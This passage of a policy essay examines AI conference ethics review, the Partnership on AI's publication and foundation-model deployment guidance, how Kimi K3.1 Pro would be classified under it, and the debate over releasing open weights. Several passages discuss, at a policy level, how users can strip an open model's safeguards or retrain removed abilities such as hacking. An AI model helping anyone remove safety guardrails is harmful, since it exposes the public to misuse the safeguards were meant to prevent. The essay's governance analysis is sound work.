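The specialist ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Based on figures from Bengio and colleagues, when two of them read the same paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. PAI had left open who would flag papers for its separate panel, and had no agreed definition of risky research to give them. The NeurIPS results suggest that these were serious omissions, because a dangerous paper's chance of reaching the ethics reviewers there depended heavily on who happened to review it first.

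The NeurIPS 2022 ethics review had similar trouble. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track came without any category of concern, and 103 of those had no apparent ethical issue. The proportion of real problems was higher in the datasets track, where ethics reviewers confirmed issues in 31 of 81 flagged papers. They considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the track's chairs. Participants were still asking whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone. Luccioni and colleagues wanted the conference to educate authors about harms and dual uses "rather than to impose penalties".

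NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions. It also revised the 2022 total from 500 to 474, and took the falling rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be right, but the 2021 experiment makes it hard to conclude much from a small change in how often reviewers flag papers. In 2023 the organisers also began requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, which could have discouraged casual flags.

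Most of these cases concerned consent, privacy, copyright, underpaid annotators or datasets that their creators had withdrawn, rather than misuse of the findings. PAI would have classed most of these issues as research ethics, not downstream consequences. The category closest to PAI's concern, inappropriate applications and impact, applied to about a fifth of flagged main-track papers in both 2021 and 2023. The totals therefore considerably overstate how often anyone at NeurIPS considered whether publishing a paper would help somebody do harm.

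### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, and its current written rules are stricter than the early ones. In the handbook for its main track, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider negative impacts, and may discuss them anywhere in the paper within the page limit. Reviewers and area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, may flag possible violations of the code for an ethics committee. The committee comments on papers but cannot reject them. The programme chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality.

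Rejections on ethical grounds seem to be rare. In its May 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) said that it might reject papers for gross violations "in rare situations", and that in past cases it had given the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Outsiders can do little to check how well the process works, because NeurIPS publishes the ethics review of an accepted paper only if its authors choose to.

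The NeurIPS code has a few provisions close to what PAI wanted. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Those who find a security flaw in somebody's system should follow the owner's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal, a stricter rule than any in the white paper. Penalties for violations can include withdrawing a paper's published status and giving the authors' names to other conferences.

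The researchers in the imagined face-swapping case would thus have to consider whether their method could help people deceive others or impersonate public figures, both of which the code mentions. If a reviewer flagged the paper, an ethics reviewer might suggest restricting access to the code. Cutting training details from the paper would be harder, since NeurIPS also expects authors to give enough information for others to reproduce their results. PAI had warned in 2020 that conference rules on openness could conflict with caution in this way. The researchers could also have posted the whole paper online before submitting it, which NeurIPS allows.

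The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest meetings, comes closer to PAI's fifth recommendation. For 2026, ICML allowed unlimited space for an impact statement, outside the main text's eight-page limit. The year before, it had already asked authors who used copyrighted material in their datasets to address this in the statement. ICML's *Research Ethics*, adapted from the NeurIPS code, tells authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and strongly encourages them to propose remedies. In its scoring instructions for 2026, ICML reserved the two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and listed unaddressed ones among the grounds for the lowest score.

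Both conferences instruct reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being candid about negative impacts, as PAI had also advised. Smaller venues are still adding their own rules. The European conference ECML PKDD drafted a code in February 2026, and ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) cites the code of another conference, ICLR, as its inspiration. Conferences have mostly borrowed from each other, and any contribution from PAI is hard to isolate.

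Volume is a problem for all of them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions, more than double the number in 2020. If main-track reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate, there would be almost 700 ethics cases in a single summer. For 2026, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks. Designing a staged release or a redaction at that pace would be difficult.

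### Did anyone set up the separate panel?

None of these venues fully set up the panel that PAI's sixth recommendation proposed. The closest match was the 2020 NeurIPS process, which NeurIPS (2021) described as a separate track for papers flagged for ethical reasons. Like PAI's proposed panel, it used outside experts, considered only papers otherwise good enough to accept, and could lead to rejection. The process preceded the white paper, and within a year NeurIPS dropped its most distinctive feature, the restriction to otherwise acceptable papers, and began sending every flagged paper to ethics review.

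Another early version came from computational linguistics. The 2021 conference of NAACL, the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, had a 36-member ethics committee under Emily M. Bender and Karën Fort. Reviewers and area chairs sent it about 150 papers, and it advised the programme chairs, who made the decisions. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that the programme chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and eventually rejected one of them. The conference met in June 2021, a month after PAI published its white paper, so the committee cannot have been a response to it either.

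In their report, NAACL (2021), the committee's chairs hoped that reviewers would eventually consider societal impact routinely, alongside qualities such as clarity. They did not see a separate process as the goal. Their approach suits problems that ordinary reviewers can learn to notice, such as a missing consent form or a withdrawn dataset. For questions of misuse, PAI's case for separate experts is stronger.

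PAI returned to the subject in 2022, working with other research institutes. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described two recent changes outside the conferences. The journal had announced that it would ask for an ethical statement when research involves identifying individuals or related sensitive data. Its staff had contributed to the white paper, so this is one of the more plausible cases of PAI's influence on a publisher, though the requirement is narrow. At Stanford University, researchers applying for AI funding now had to identify risks to society and explain how their project's design would reduce them.

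### Review inside the laboratories

Conference ethics reviewers can read only the papers submitted to them. At NeurIPS 2020, 39% of accepted papers had at least one author from industry and 13% had one from Google, so companies were publishing a good deal. But if a company keeps a finding to itself, the only review of that work is the company's own, which is the subject of PAI's third recommendation.

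Luccioni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started internal ethics reviews that helped decide whether projects went ahead, and that all three had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Luccioni and colleagues chaired that process and so had an interest in its influence, but their claim is specific. They do not mention PAI.

Stanford's process is the best documented of the three and comes closest to what PAI recommended. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues that conferences enforce their requirements only at the end of research, after researchers have chosen their data, models and evaluation methods. Stanford therefore asks its questions when researchers apply for funding. Because answering them is a condition of funding, researchers can't ignore them as they could a seminar discussion in PAI's informal version.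 The paper appeared in June 2021, so Stanford must have been designing the process before PAI made its recommendation.

Companies have disclosed much less, though Google had outlined its review process at a high level by 2021. On its project page, the Partnership on AI had described a range of possible reviews, from a checklist a researcher completes alone to an approval process with several stages. It also listed pressures that could distort them. Researchers need publications, and a company may gain market power by giving away software that others come to depend on, so both have reasons to publish too much. Excessive caution and the wish to keep an advance from competitors can lead them to publish too little. PAI also imagined a talented young researcher choosing an employer with no review because publishing everything would be better for a career.

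In the white paper, the Partnership on AI warned that real concerns about consequences are hard to distinguish from efforts to protect valuable technology. A good example is the Financial Times report in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The word "strategic" suggests a commercial motive. So does the fixed period, because a method that would help criminals will usually still help them six months later.

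Neither clue is conclusive. PAI itself suggested fixed release dates as one way to publish responsibly, and a company that cared only about its competitors might also set a fixed date.

Whom the laboratory tells during the delay would be better evidence of its motives. Others can't prepare during six months of silence, so a laboratory worried about fake video, for instance, would have good reason to warn the people who build detectors, while one protecting its lead over rivals would have reason to warn nobody. Even this test can fail. PAI pointed out that it is hard to find the right people to warn without revealing that the technology exists, which may itself be dangerous. A laboratory could sincerely give that as its reason for silence, and outsiders would have no way to check.

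On the same project page, PAI had suggested a possible remedy, which was a pool of security specialists, social scientists, risk analysts and members of affected communities who would advise on difficult publication decisions under strict non-disclosure agreements. PAI or a similar organisation would choose experts for each case, and laboratories that followed their advice might earn a certificate. Such a group could have read a withheld paper and confirmed that the danger was real without passing the contents to a competitor. By the time of the white paper, PAI had reduced the proposal to the database of experts, which would not have been enough for a laboratory that wanted to prove its motives for withholding a paper.

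## How the 2023 guidance sorts models and assigns practices

PAI's 2023 guidance addresses deployment, which the white paper had mostly left for later. PAI wrote it for "model providers", organisations that train foundation models for others to build on. It covers the models and the providers' own interfaces to them, such as chatbots. On the guidance website, Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, providers answer a few questions about what their model can do and how they plan to release it. The site then shows the practices PAI suggests for that case.

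### How PAI drafted it

PAI formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI in December 2022, according to the timeline in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. The committee's discussions led to an April 2023 workshop, co-hosted by IBM, where dozens of experts began work on what PAI then called shared protocols. In its announcement, *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, PAI said it was starting with deployment because the way developers release large models influences how far the models spread and the consequences of their use. PAI listed testing, monitoring and "the possibility of halting deployment" among the steps that needed attention.

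Over the summer, PAI developed the text with a working group from AI companies, research institutes and civil society groups. More than 40 institutions took part in the whole process. As in 2021, PAI cautioned against reading the result as the view of any contributor or organisation.

The Partnership on AI (2023) released the guidance in London on 24 October, eight days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and invited comments until 15 January 2024. It expected to publish an updated version in the spring, but the update came later and in parts. In July 2024 PAI published advice on how the companies that train, adapt, host and use open models should share responsibility for them. In November 2024 it reissued parts of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) as three checklists. These differ in several places from the lists still on the website, including in the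 definition of a frontier model.

### Sorting a model

A developer first chooses one of three model types. The specialised type is for models with a narrow task and little ability outside it, and PAI's example is music generation. The advanced type covers most well-known models. A model needs to meet only one of four criteria to belong there: it can produce text, sound or video that people struggle to tell from the real thing, it could help with impersonation, disinformation or an attack, it is useful across many contexts, or it handles several kinds of media. The face-swapping method from the 2021 example would therefore be advanced, even though its task is narrow. The third type, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", is for general-purpose models that significantly advance capabilities beyond the current state of the art. If a model doesn't fit neatly into one type, PAI tells the developer to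 choose the more capable one.

PAI defines a foundation model as one with generally applicable functions, designed for use in a variety of contexts. The specialised type fits this definition poorly; a music generator, for example, hardly meets it. PAI seems to have preferred covering too much to leaving out the least capable models.

The second choice is the type of release: open access, restricted access, closed development or research release. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release is for demonstrations and experimental models that would need much more work before anyone could sell them. Developers who plan to widen access in steps should choose the type that fits their current stage, then choose again when they reach the next one.

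Finally, the developer can say that the release is a major update, such as one that adds video to a text model or connects it to live databases. This does not change the list, but the site adds a short recommendation to revisit the guidelines given the model's new abilities.

### The 22 guidelines

PAI draws every list from the same 22 guidelines, which it groups by stage.

| Stage | Guidelines |
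|---|---|
| Research and development (5) | Scan for new risks; iterate responsibly; look for security weaknesses; produce a "pre-systems card"; set up risk management |
| Before deployment (6) | Evaluate the model internally; have outsiders evaluate it; red-team it; report publicly on its ingredients and effects; document it for other developers; set up safeguards |
| After deployment (4) | Monitor use; report incidents; plan for decommissioning; develop standards for transparency reports |
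| Effects on society, throughout (7) | Support outside inspection; source labour responsibly; examine effects on human rights; collect feedback; measure environmental effects; disclose synthetic content; disclose severe risks to the labour market |

PAI lists up to two levels of practices under each guideline. Baseline practices are "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance", and recommended practices go further where they apply. In red-teaming, for example, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For advanced models, the baseline practices include hiring independent experts to do some of this testing, and the recommended practices add working with other organisations to improve the methods.

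In some lists, certain guidelines have no baseline practices. A developer making a research release of a specialised model gets eight guidelines. Four of them, including safeguards and monitoring, contain only recommended practices, so the developer could skip those four and still meet PAI's suggested minimum.

### The guidelines that affect release

Two of the guidelines that bear most directly on release apply only to frontier models. Under responsible iteration, developers forecast a model's capabilities before they build it. They first test a smaller version for risks, fix what they find and revise the forecast. They then deploy the full model in limited, experimental settings and study the effects before considering a wider release. This resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 but starts much earlier. PAI calls responsible iteration "emerging and less-explored".

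The other is the pre-systems card, which PAI wants frontier developers to write before research begins. It resembles the system card that developers often publish at launch to describe how they tested a model and what they found, but it sets out their plans for training data, testing and safety evaluations. Developers would submit it to regulators where the law requires this. At the recommended level, they would also write a safety case, an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop, and show the card to independent experts. This applies the main idea of the 2021 white paper, that plans are easier to change than finished work, to individual models.

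The guidance recommends outside evaluation starting with the advanced type. Developers should give external researchers controlled access to the model and have independent parties audit it. For a frontier model with restricted release, PAI adds that evaluators need enough access, computing power and time to do the job before deployment. Otherwise, a developer could let evaluators in for a couple of days and count the guideline as met. PAI concedes that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge".

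Both staff and outside experts should red-team models throughout development. Developers should choose outside testers in a way that keeps them independent and gives them a reason to find flaws, a practice that PAI moves from the recommended level to the baseline for frontier models with restricted release.

For all three kinds of testing (internal, external and red-teaming), PAI tells developers to address the risks they find and "adapt deployment plans accordingly". It does not say what result should delay or prevent a release. Under the risk management guideline, developers are supposed to decide for themselves when a model should not be released.

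Safeguards depend heavily on the type of release. With restricted access, developers can verify who their users are, limit the number of requests, filter content and check regularly whether people have found ways around the controls. Open access removes most of these options. For advanced open models, PAI's baseline is a licence that prohibits harmful uses, together with safety features that people cannot easily remove after release.

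In the second half of that baseline, the Partnership on AI set a minimum that developers did not yet know how to meet reliably. Its November 2024 checklist for open models described research on durable safeguards as being at a fairly early stage. One idea it mentioned was a model that stops working when somebody tampers with its guardrails.

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this in 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights. This should hold up better than training a model to refuse, since users have less to unlock. But anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could train the ability back in.

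Decommissioning also differs between open and restricted release. A developer that controls its model can restrict it to fewer uses, suspend it while fixing a problem, or retire it for good. PAI asks such developers to decide in advance when they would do each. A developer that has published the weights can stop hosting them or change the licence, but PAI notes that the developer will "in effect be unable to decommission" the systems other people have built.

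### What each combination gets

Counting the guidelines on the website for all twelve combinations gives the following.

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 8 | 13 |

Under restricted access, the lists for advanced and frontier models differ by three guidelines: responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and the disclosure of labour-market risks. For frontier models with open access, PAI gives no list and instead advises developers, in two short paragraphs, to start with staged and restricted release.

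The Partnership on AI said in its October 2023 summary that the guidance scales up "for more capable models and more available release types". This is broadly true for capability, but it is true for release types only when closed development is compared with all the others. Open access never has a longer list of practices than restricted access, even though it is irreversible.

A fair explanation for the shorter open-access lists is that many of the guidelines depend on developers having some control over the model, and developers have less control when they publish the weights. For specialised models, the only guideline that applies to restricted access but not to open access is support for outside inspection, which outsiders need less when they can download the model. The length of a list therefore reflects what a developer can do more than how dangerous the release is.

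The counts also don't show differences within a guideline. Before releasing the weights of an advanced model, developers should test whether other people could remove its safeguards by training it further. PAI makes this a baseline practice for open access and leaves it out of the restricted list, which is sensible. It is harder to explain why support for outside inspection is a baseline practice for a specialised model behind an interface but only a recommended one for an advanced model behind an interface. Taken literally, this means PAI expects more openness to auditors from the developer of a music generator than from the developer of a general chatbot.

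The closed frontier list has a more serious problem. On the website, the practices for the pre-systems card appear under the guideline on security weaknesses, where the security practices should be. This looks like an editing mistake, and it leaves developers of closed frontier models with no security practices. The Partnership on AI restored the security practices in its November 2024 checklist for closed frontier models. That checklist omits the pre-systems card, so only developers who read the website version are asked for one.

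PAI had also changed what "closed" means. On the website, closed development is a phase before any possible public release. PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the post that introduced the checklists, describes companies building models directly into their products without releasing them, as they already do with recommender systems. The list for closed development still has only eight guidelines, which don't include monitoring, incident reporting or outside evaluation. Leaving these out is defensible for a model that only a company's staff can use, but much less so for one inside a product with millions of users.

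For advanced models with open access, the November checklist replaces the website's list with 15 measures to prevent, detect and respond to misuse. PAI names the businesses responsible for each measure, which are not always the developer. For example, it says hosting services should moderate the models that people upload, and application developers should add filters suited to their own product. PAI also acknowledges weaknesses in these measures, such as that licences are hard to enforce and that strict ones may drive users to models with fewer restrictions.

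### Is Kimi K3.1 Pro a frontier model?

The choice of model type has the largest effect on which practices the guidance assigns to a developer, and the frontier type is the hardest to apply. PAI uses four questions to identify a frontier model. Does the model enable significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art? Does it use far more parameters or computing power than is currently standard? Does it show self-learning abilities beyond those of current AI? Does the developer let it carry out commands or act directly in the real world through released interfaces or applications?

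Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test case because it led all open-weight models in early December 2026. Moonshot AI launched it on 23 October through its own apps and programming interface, and published its weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so the release type is open access.

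Kimi K3.1 Pro did not significantly advance the state of the art in capability, because it ranked second at launch. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. This was still a remarkable result for a model whose weights were about to become public.

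The answer is probably no for scale too, though this is less clear-cut. Moonshot AI's download page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. This is enormous, but Kimi K3 was the same size when Moonshot released it in July. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the two share a base and differ mainly in the later stages of training, for which Moonshot used substantially more computing power than before. That increase doesn't show that Moonshot used far more than other developers do, and the current standard is hard to tell because many developers of closed models don't publish such figures.

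PAI does not define self-learning. If it means that a model keeps improving by itself after release, there is no obvious reason to count Kimi K3.1 Pro as self-learning. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model's gains came from more training by Moonshot and were largest in tasks that involve repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision.

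The answer to the last question is yes. The launch page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, lists a coding tool and a browser extension among the products, and a model that edits files, runs programs or operates a browser does more than passively process information.

Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore meets one of the four criteria. On its website, PAI asks whether "any" of the four apply, so meeting one makes the model frontier. In the November 2024 checklists, PAI wrote that a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some of these criteria". Most people would take "some" to mean more than one, which would make the model advanced instead.

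The guidance Moonshot would have received from PAI depends on how its model is classified. If it was an advanced open model, Moonshot would have received 19 guidelines from the website or 15 measures from the checklist. If it was a frontier model, Moonshot would have received all 22 guidelines on 23 October, when the model was available only through its own services. If Moonshot had then returned to the site when it published the weights on 4 November, as PAI instructs, it would have found no list of guidelines, only advice to begin with restricted access. Moonshot had already restricted access for the previous twelve days.

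PAI's checklist for open models introduces a third wording. It recommends staged release for frontier developers whose models show exceptional self-learning or can act in the real world, and does not mention capability or scale. The sentence is unclear about whether a model needs both features. If one is enough, Kimi K3.1 Pro would again count as a frontier model, although wording that PAI published in the same month seemed to exclude it.

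### A frontier that moves

PAI's examples show that it set a high threshold for the frontier type in 2023. It put GPT-4, Claude and Llama in the advanced type, even though GPT-4 was one of the most capable models at the time. For the frontier type, it named no model and gave only "extremely large multimodal models" as an example. PAI also described the guidance as covering models "from existing to frontier", which suggests that it thought frontier models did not exist yet.

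With a definition relative to the state of the art, PAI doesn't have to revise a number every time models improve, as it would with a threshold for computing power. Under this definition, the most caution also goes to models whose effects nobody has had a chance to observe. Once a capability has been in public use for some months, developers should know more about how people abuse it.

The drawback is that a model can stop being frontier without becoming safer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The delay was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap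 at about four months.

None of these open models was ahead of the best closed ones when its weights came out, so none would have counted as frontier on general capability. As long as that pattern holds, PAI's first question will almost never apply to an open release. A developer with a record-breaking model could also wait a few months for competitors to catch up, then publish its weights as an advanced model. PAI's definition may also exclude a model that is far ahead in one dangerous area but not in overall scores, because it refers to advances "across modalities".

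The closed state of the art is arguably the wrong comparison for open releases. Even after months of using a closed model, people have seen it only with the developer's filters and monitoring in place. The first open model at the same level is the first that anyone can run without them. If PAI compared open models with the best weights already available to the public, there would have been a much stronger case for calling Kimi K3.1 Pro frontier. On 3 December it scored 337 on the index Raschka used, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 but ahead of the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, at 323.

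The question about real-world action has the opposite problem, because PAI set a fixed standard. Tools that write and run code or operate a browser are now ordinary products. Under the "any" rule, a mediocre general-purpose model counts as frontier once its developer connects it to one of these tools, however far it later falls behind. Requiring "at least some" of the criteria would exclude most of these models. It would also fit PAI's short description of frontier models in its November 2024 post, as those that "advance the current state of the art". But PAI did not add the new wording to the website, where developers choose their model type.

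## What the guidance says about withholding frontier models

The Partnership on AI (PAI) website gives three sentences of guidance, instead of a checklist, to a developer that says it has a frontier model and wants to publish the weights. PAI recommends that such developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" to establish confidence in their risk management before considering an open release, because these models may have unprecedented capabilities that nobody has tested enough in use. Once the field has better-established practices, open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

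This is the closest PAI came to advising developers to withhold a model's weights, and the wording is loose enough that people have read it quite differently.

### What the three sentences leave open

"Initially" could mean almost any length of time. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2, while Moonshot AI kept Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services for twelve days, and both companies could say they had started cautiously. "Err towards" is advice for cases of doubt, so a developer that feels sure of its model could conclude that PAI's advice doesn't apply to it.

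The restricted stage is supposed to "establish confidence in risk management", but PAI does not say whose confidence counts. A company about to launch a product has commercial reasons to feel confident early. PAI tells developers to let external researchers and independent auditors test frontier models during this stage, but it does not make the move to open release depend on what those outsiders conclude.

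Restricted access also gives imperfect evidence of how safe a model will be after open release, because the developer's filters and usage limits prevent many abuses during the restricted stage but not afterwards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out that safe behaviour under restricted conditions may not last after release, because users can disable the safeguards or train new abilities into the model. A developer can prepare for this by trying to remove its own safeguards before publication. PAI includes this test among its baseline practices for advanced open models, but not in its list for frontier models with restricted access. Because PAI has no list for a later stage, a frontier developer that follows its advice to start with restricted access is never told to run the test.

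PAI does not define "adequate safeguards" or say who should demonstrate them to whom. A developer could decide privately that its safeguards are adequate, or it could invite independent experts to try to break them and publish what they find. The standard would also be hard to set. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how effective safeguards for open models will ultimately be, and that they can be expected to resist only some degree of tampering. No frontier model may ever qualify if "adequate" means that nobody can remove the safeguards, but the condition is fairly easy to meet if it means only that removing them takes some effort.

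Even a convincing demonstration of safeguards might not be enough for open release, since the Partnership on AI (PAI) also ties open access to the maturing of "practices and norms", which no single developer controls. In its summary of the guidance, PAI recommends restricted access "until adequate safeguards are demonstrated", which implies that demonstrating them ends the restriction, but in the full text doing so only makes open release a possibility.

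PAI sorts the practices it lists for other frontier releases into baseline and recommended ones, but it gives the three sentences neither label. The guidance therefore states no minimum for a frontier developer that publishes its weights.

Some of this vagueness was reasonable in October 2023. PAI seems to have thought that frontier models did not exist yet, and any fixed waiting period would have been a guess. The vagueness became harder to defend a year later, when PAI had the chance to revise the text.

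### When a model should not be released

PAI covers outright refusal to release a model in a separate guideline, on risk management. As a baseline practice, developers should set up structures such as independent safety boards and ethics reviews, and use them to write guidelines on release, including "when a model should not be released". This goes further than the advice on open frontier models in that it covers release by any route. PAI also asks the same of a developer that publishes the weights of a specialised model, such as a music generator.

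PAI leaves the criteria entirely to the company. One developer might decide never to release a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, while another might withhold a model only if its lawyers expect a lawsuit. Both would meet PAI's suggested minimum. The safety boards are only an example of a suitable structure, so a company could also leave the decision to the executives in charge of the launch.

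In the frontier lists, sharing information about these internal processes with the public is a recommended practice, one level above the minimum. A company can therefore keep its criteria private, and outsiders could not then tell whether it had broken them. Writing down in advance what would stop a release still has some value, because safety staff can cite the criteria as a launch date approaches, and managers will find it awkward to change them after seeing the test results. But PAI offered no threshold of its own and effectively asked each developer to set one.

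### Two readings of the same advice

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief that Stanford University published two months after the guidance, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) described PAI's advice in a single sentence, as a recommendation "against open release for the most capable foundation models". They themselves thought that policy should support open models, and that several proposals then under discussion would hurt open developers without reducing risk much.

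In 2024, PAI presented the same advice very differently in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was preparing a report on open models for the US president. PAI asked NTIA to recommend special restrictions on open models only where the best available evidence showed they were necessary, and only for risks that come from making the weights widely available. It also endorsed an open letter that two of its partners, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, had led in defense of openness in AI. It then quoted its three sentences on frontier models in full and called them consistent with these principles.

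PAI explained that the difficulty of recalling or monitoring an open model matters most for frontier models, whose dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly. It also restated its advice more firmly than in the original, saying that developers should not give open access to a frontier model "without first probing for those risks" and checking whether their remedies work.

Both readings can be largely right. PAI does advise against publishing a frontier model's weights when it is first ready, as Bommasani and colleagues wrote, but they left out "initially", which makes the advice sound permanent. PAI, for its part, was telling a government which restrictions to impose, whereas the three sentences are voluntary advice to companies. Someone can consistently think that a company should wait and that the law should not force it to.

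That distinction only partly resolves the conflict, because PAI applied its principle to advice as well as law. It wrote that "restrictions or specific safety guidance" for open models are warranted only when those models present greater or different risks than closed ones. This principle requires a reason for treating an open model differently, whereas under the three sentences the developer should hold back because too little is known about the model, and has to show that release is safe. The two are consistent only if ignorance about a new model, combined with the impossibility of recalling it, counts as a risk specific to openness. That position is defensible, but it means that every model PAI regards as insufficiently tested qualifies for special treatment at launch, before anyone has found evidence of a particular danger.

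### The case for caution

Seger and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument that some models should be withheld because their release can't be reversed. They concluded, much as PAI did, that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, "at least initially", but may become safe to publish later as society grows more resilient and safety mechanisms improve. One co-author, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also belonged to PAI's working group.

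The argument compares capable AI models with ordinary open-source software, where publishing the code has generally helped defenders more than attackers. Many people look for flaws, somebody fixes them, and users install the fix. Seger and colleagues expected this balance to shift for capable AI models. Finding a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, and the fix is often neither obvious nor easy. Users may never install it, and people exploiting a flaw have good reason not to. In their words, there is no "undo" function if serious harm follows.

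They thought the AI models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, and that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits. They were concerned about models likely to appear soon. They also thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, for example by giving researchers and auditors deeper access to a model that stays on the company's machines.

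Two of their recommendations go well beyond PAI's three sentences. One is that developers should assess how others might modify a model for harmful purposes before deciding whether to open-source it. The other is that governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, because developers might not adopt them voluntarily.

### The marginal-risk view

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agreed that an open release cannot be undone, and listed this among five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. They disputed how much follows from this, since a permanent release does no lasting harm if the model adds nothing to what criminals can already do. They therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed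 models or older technologies such as web search. Joelle Pineau of Meta, a vice-chair of PAI's board, was one of the 25 co-authors, so PAI had close ties to both sides of the argument.

Biological weapons show how the method works. Several studies had found that language models could supply dangerous information. Bommasani and colleagues replied that the same information was available from Wikipedia and the US National Academies, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory, equipment and considerable skill. To show marginal risk, a study therefore has to compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, rather than just record what the model outputs. If the laboratory work is the hard part of an attack, governments may do more good by screening buyers of genetic sequences than by restricting models.

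They made similar points about other kinds of misuse. Disinformation is easy to produce but hard to spread, so online platforms are a better place to intervene. Fraudulent emails usually do their damage through attached malware, and closed models can write the emails too.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that, in most cases, earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. This gap in the research does not show that the risk is small, and the Stanford brief made the same reservation.

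The brief also noted, as an exception, that the harm from open models was better documented for sexual images of children and for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The image generators responsible take far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so rules aimed at the largest models would not cover them. PAI's advice on frontier models does not cover them either, since it applies only to cutting-edge general-purpose models.

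### Replies on both sides

The two views are closest on the models that PAI was worried about. Marginal risk is easy to estimate when a new model resembles existing ones. A model that significantly advances the state of the art has no equivalent, open or closed, so its marginal risk could be as large as the harm it newly enables. Someone who accepts the marginal-risk view should be fairly willing to wait if the new ability could do serious harm. The two views differ more on an open model that has only caught up with closed ones.

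For these models, advocates of caution can object that small increases in risk add up. Suppose each of ten successive open models raises an amateur attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous model. Each increase looks negligible, but together they raise the chance by ten points, and nobody can withdraw any of the models. PAI's 2021 proportionality rule had the same weakness when applied to a series of papers that each cite the previous one.

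A reasonable answer to this is that defences improve too. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as both models and society's defences develop, and open models can help defenders find flaws in software. The objection that somebody else will publish anyway also applies here, but it is a better reason for common rules than for each developer to go ahead.

An open and a closed model with equal test scores can also differ in risk, because the closed model comes with its developer's filters and monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that attackers can get around a closed model's safeguards, but the developer can still watch for such attempts and close the attackers' accounts.

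### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By January 2025, the standard way to frame the question was marginal risk, meaning the risk of openness relative to existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness this way, but the consensus did not settle what developers should do with the resulting assessments.

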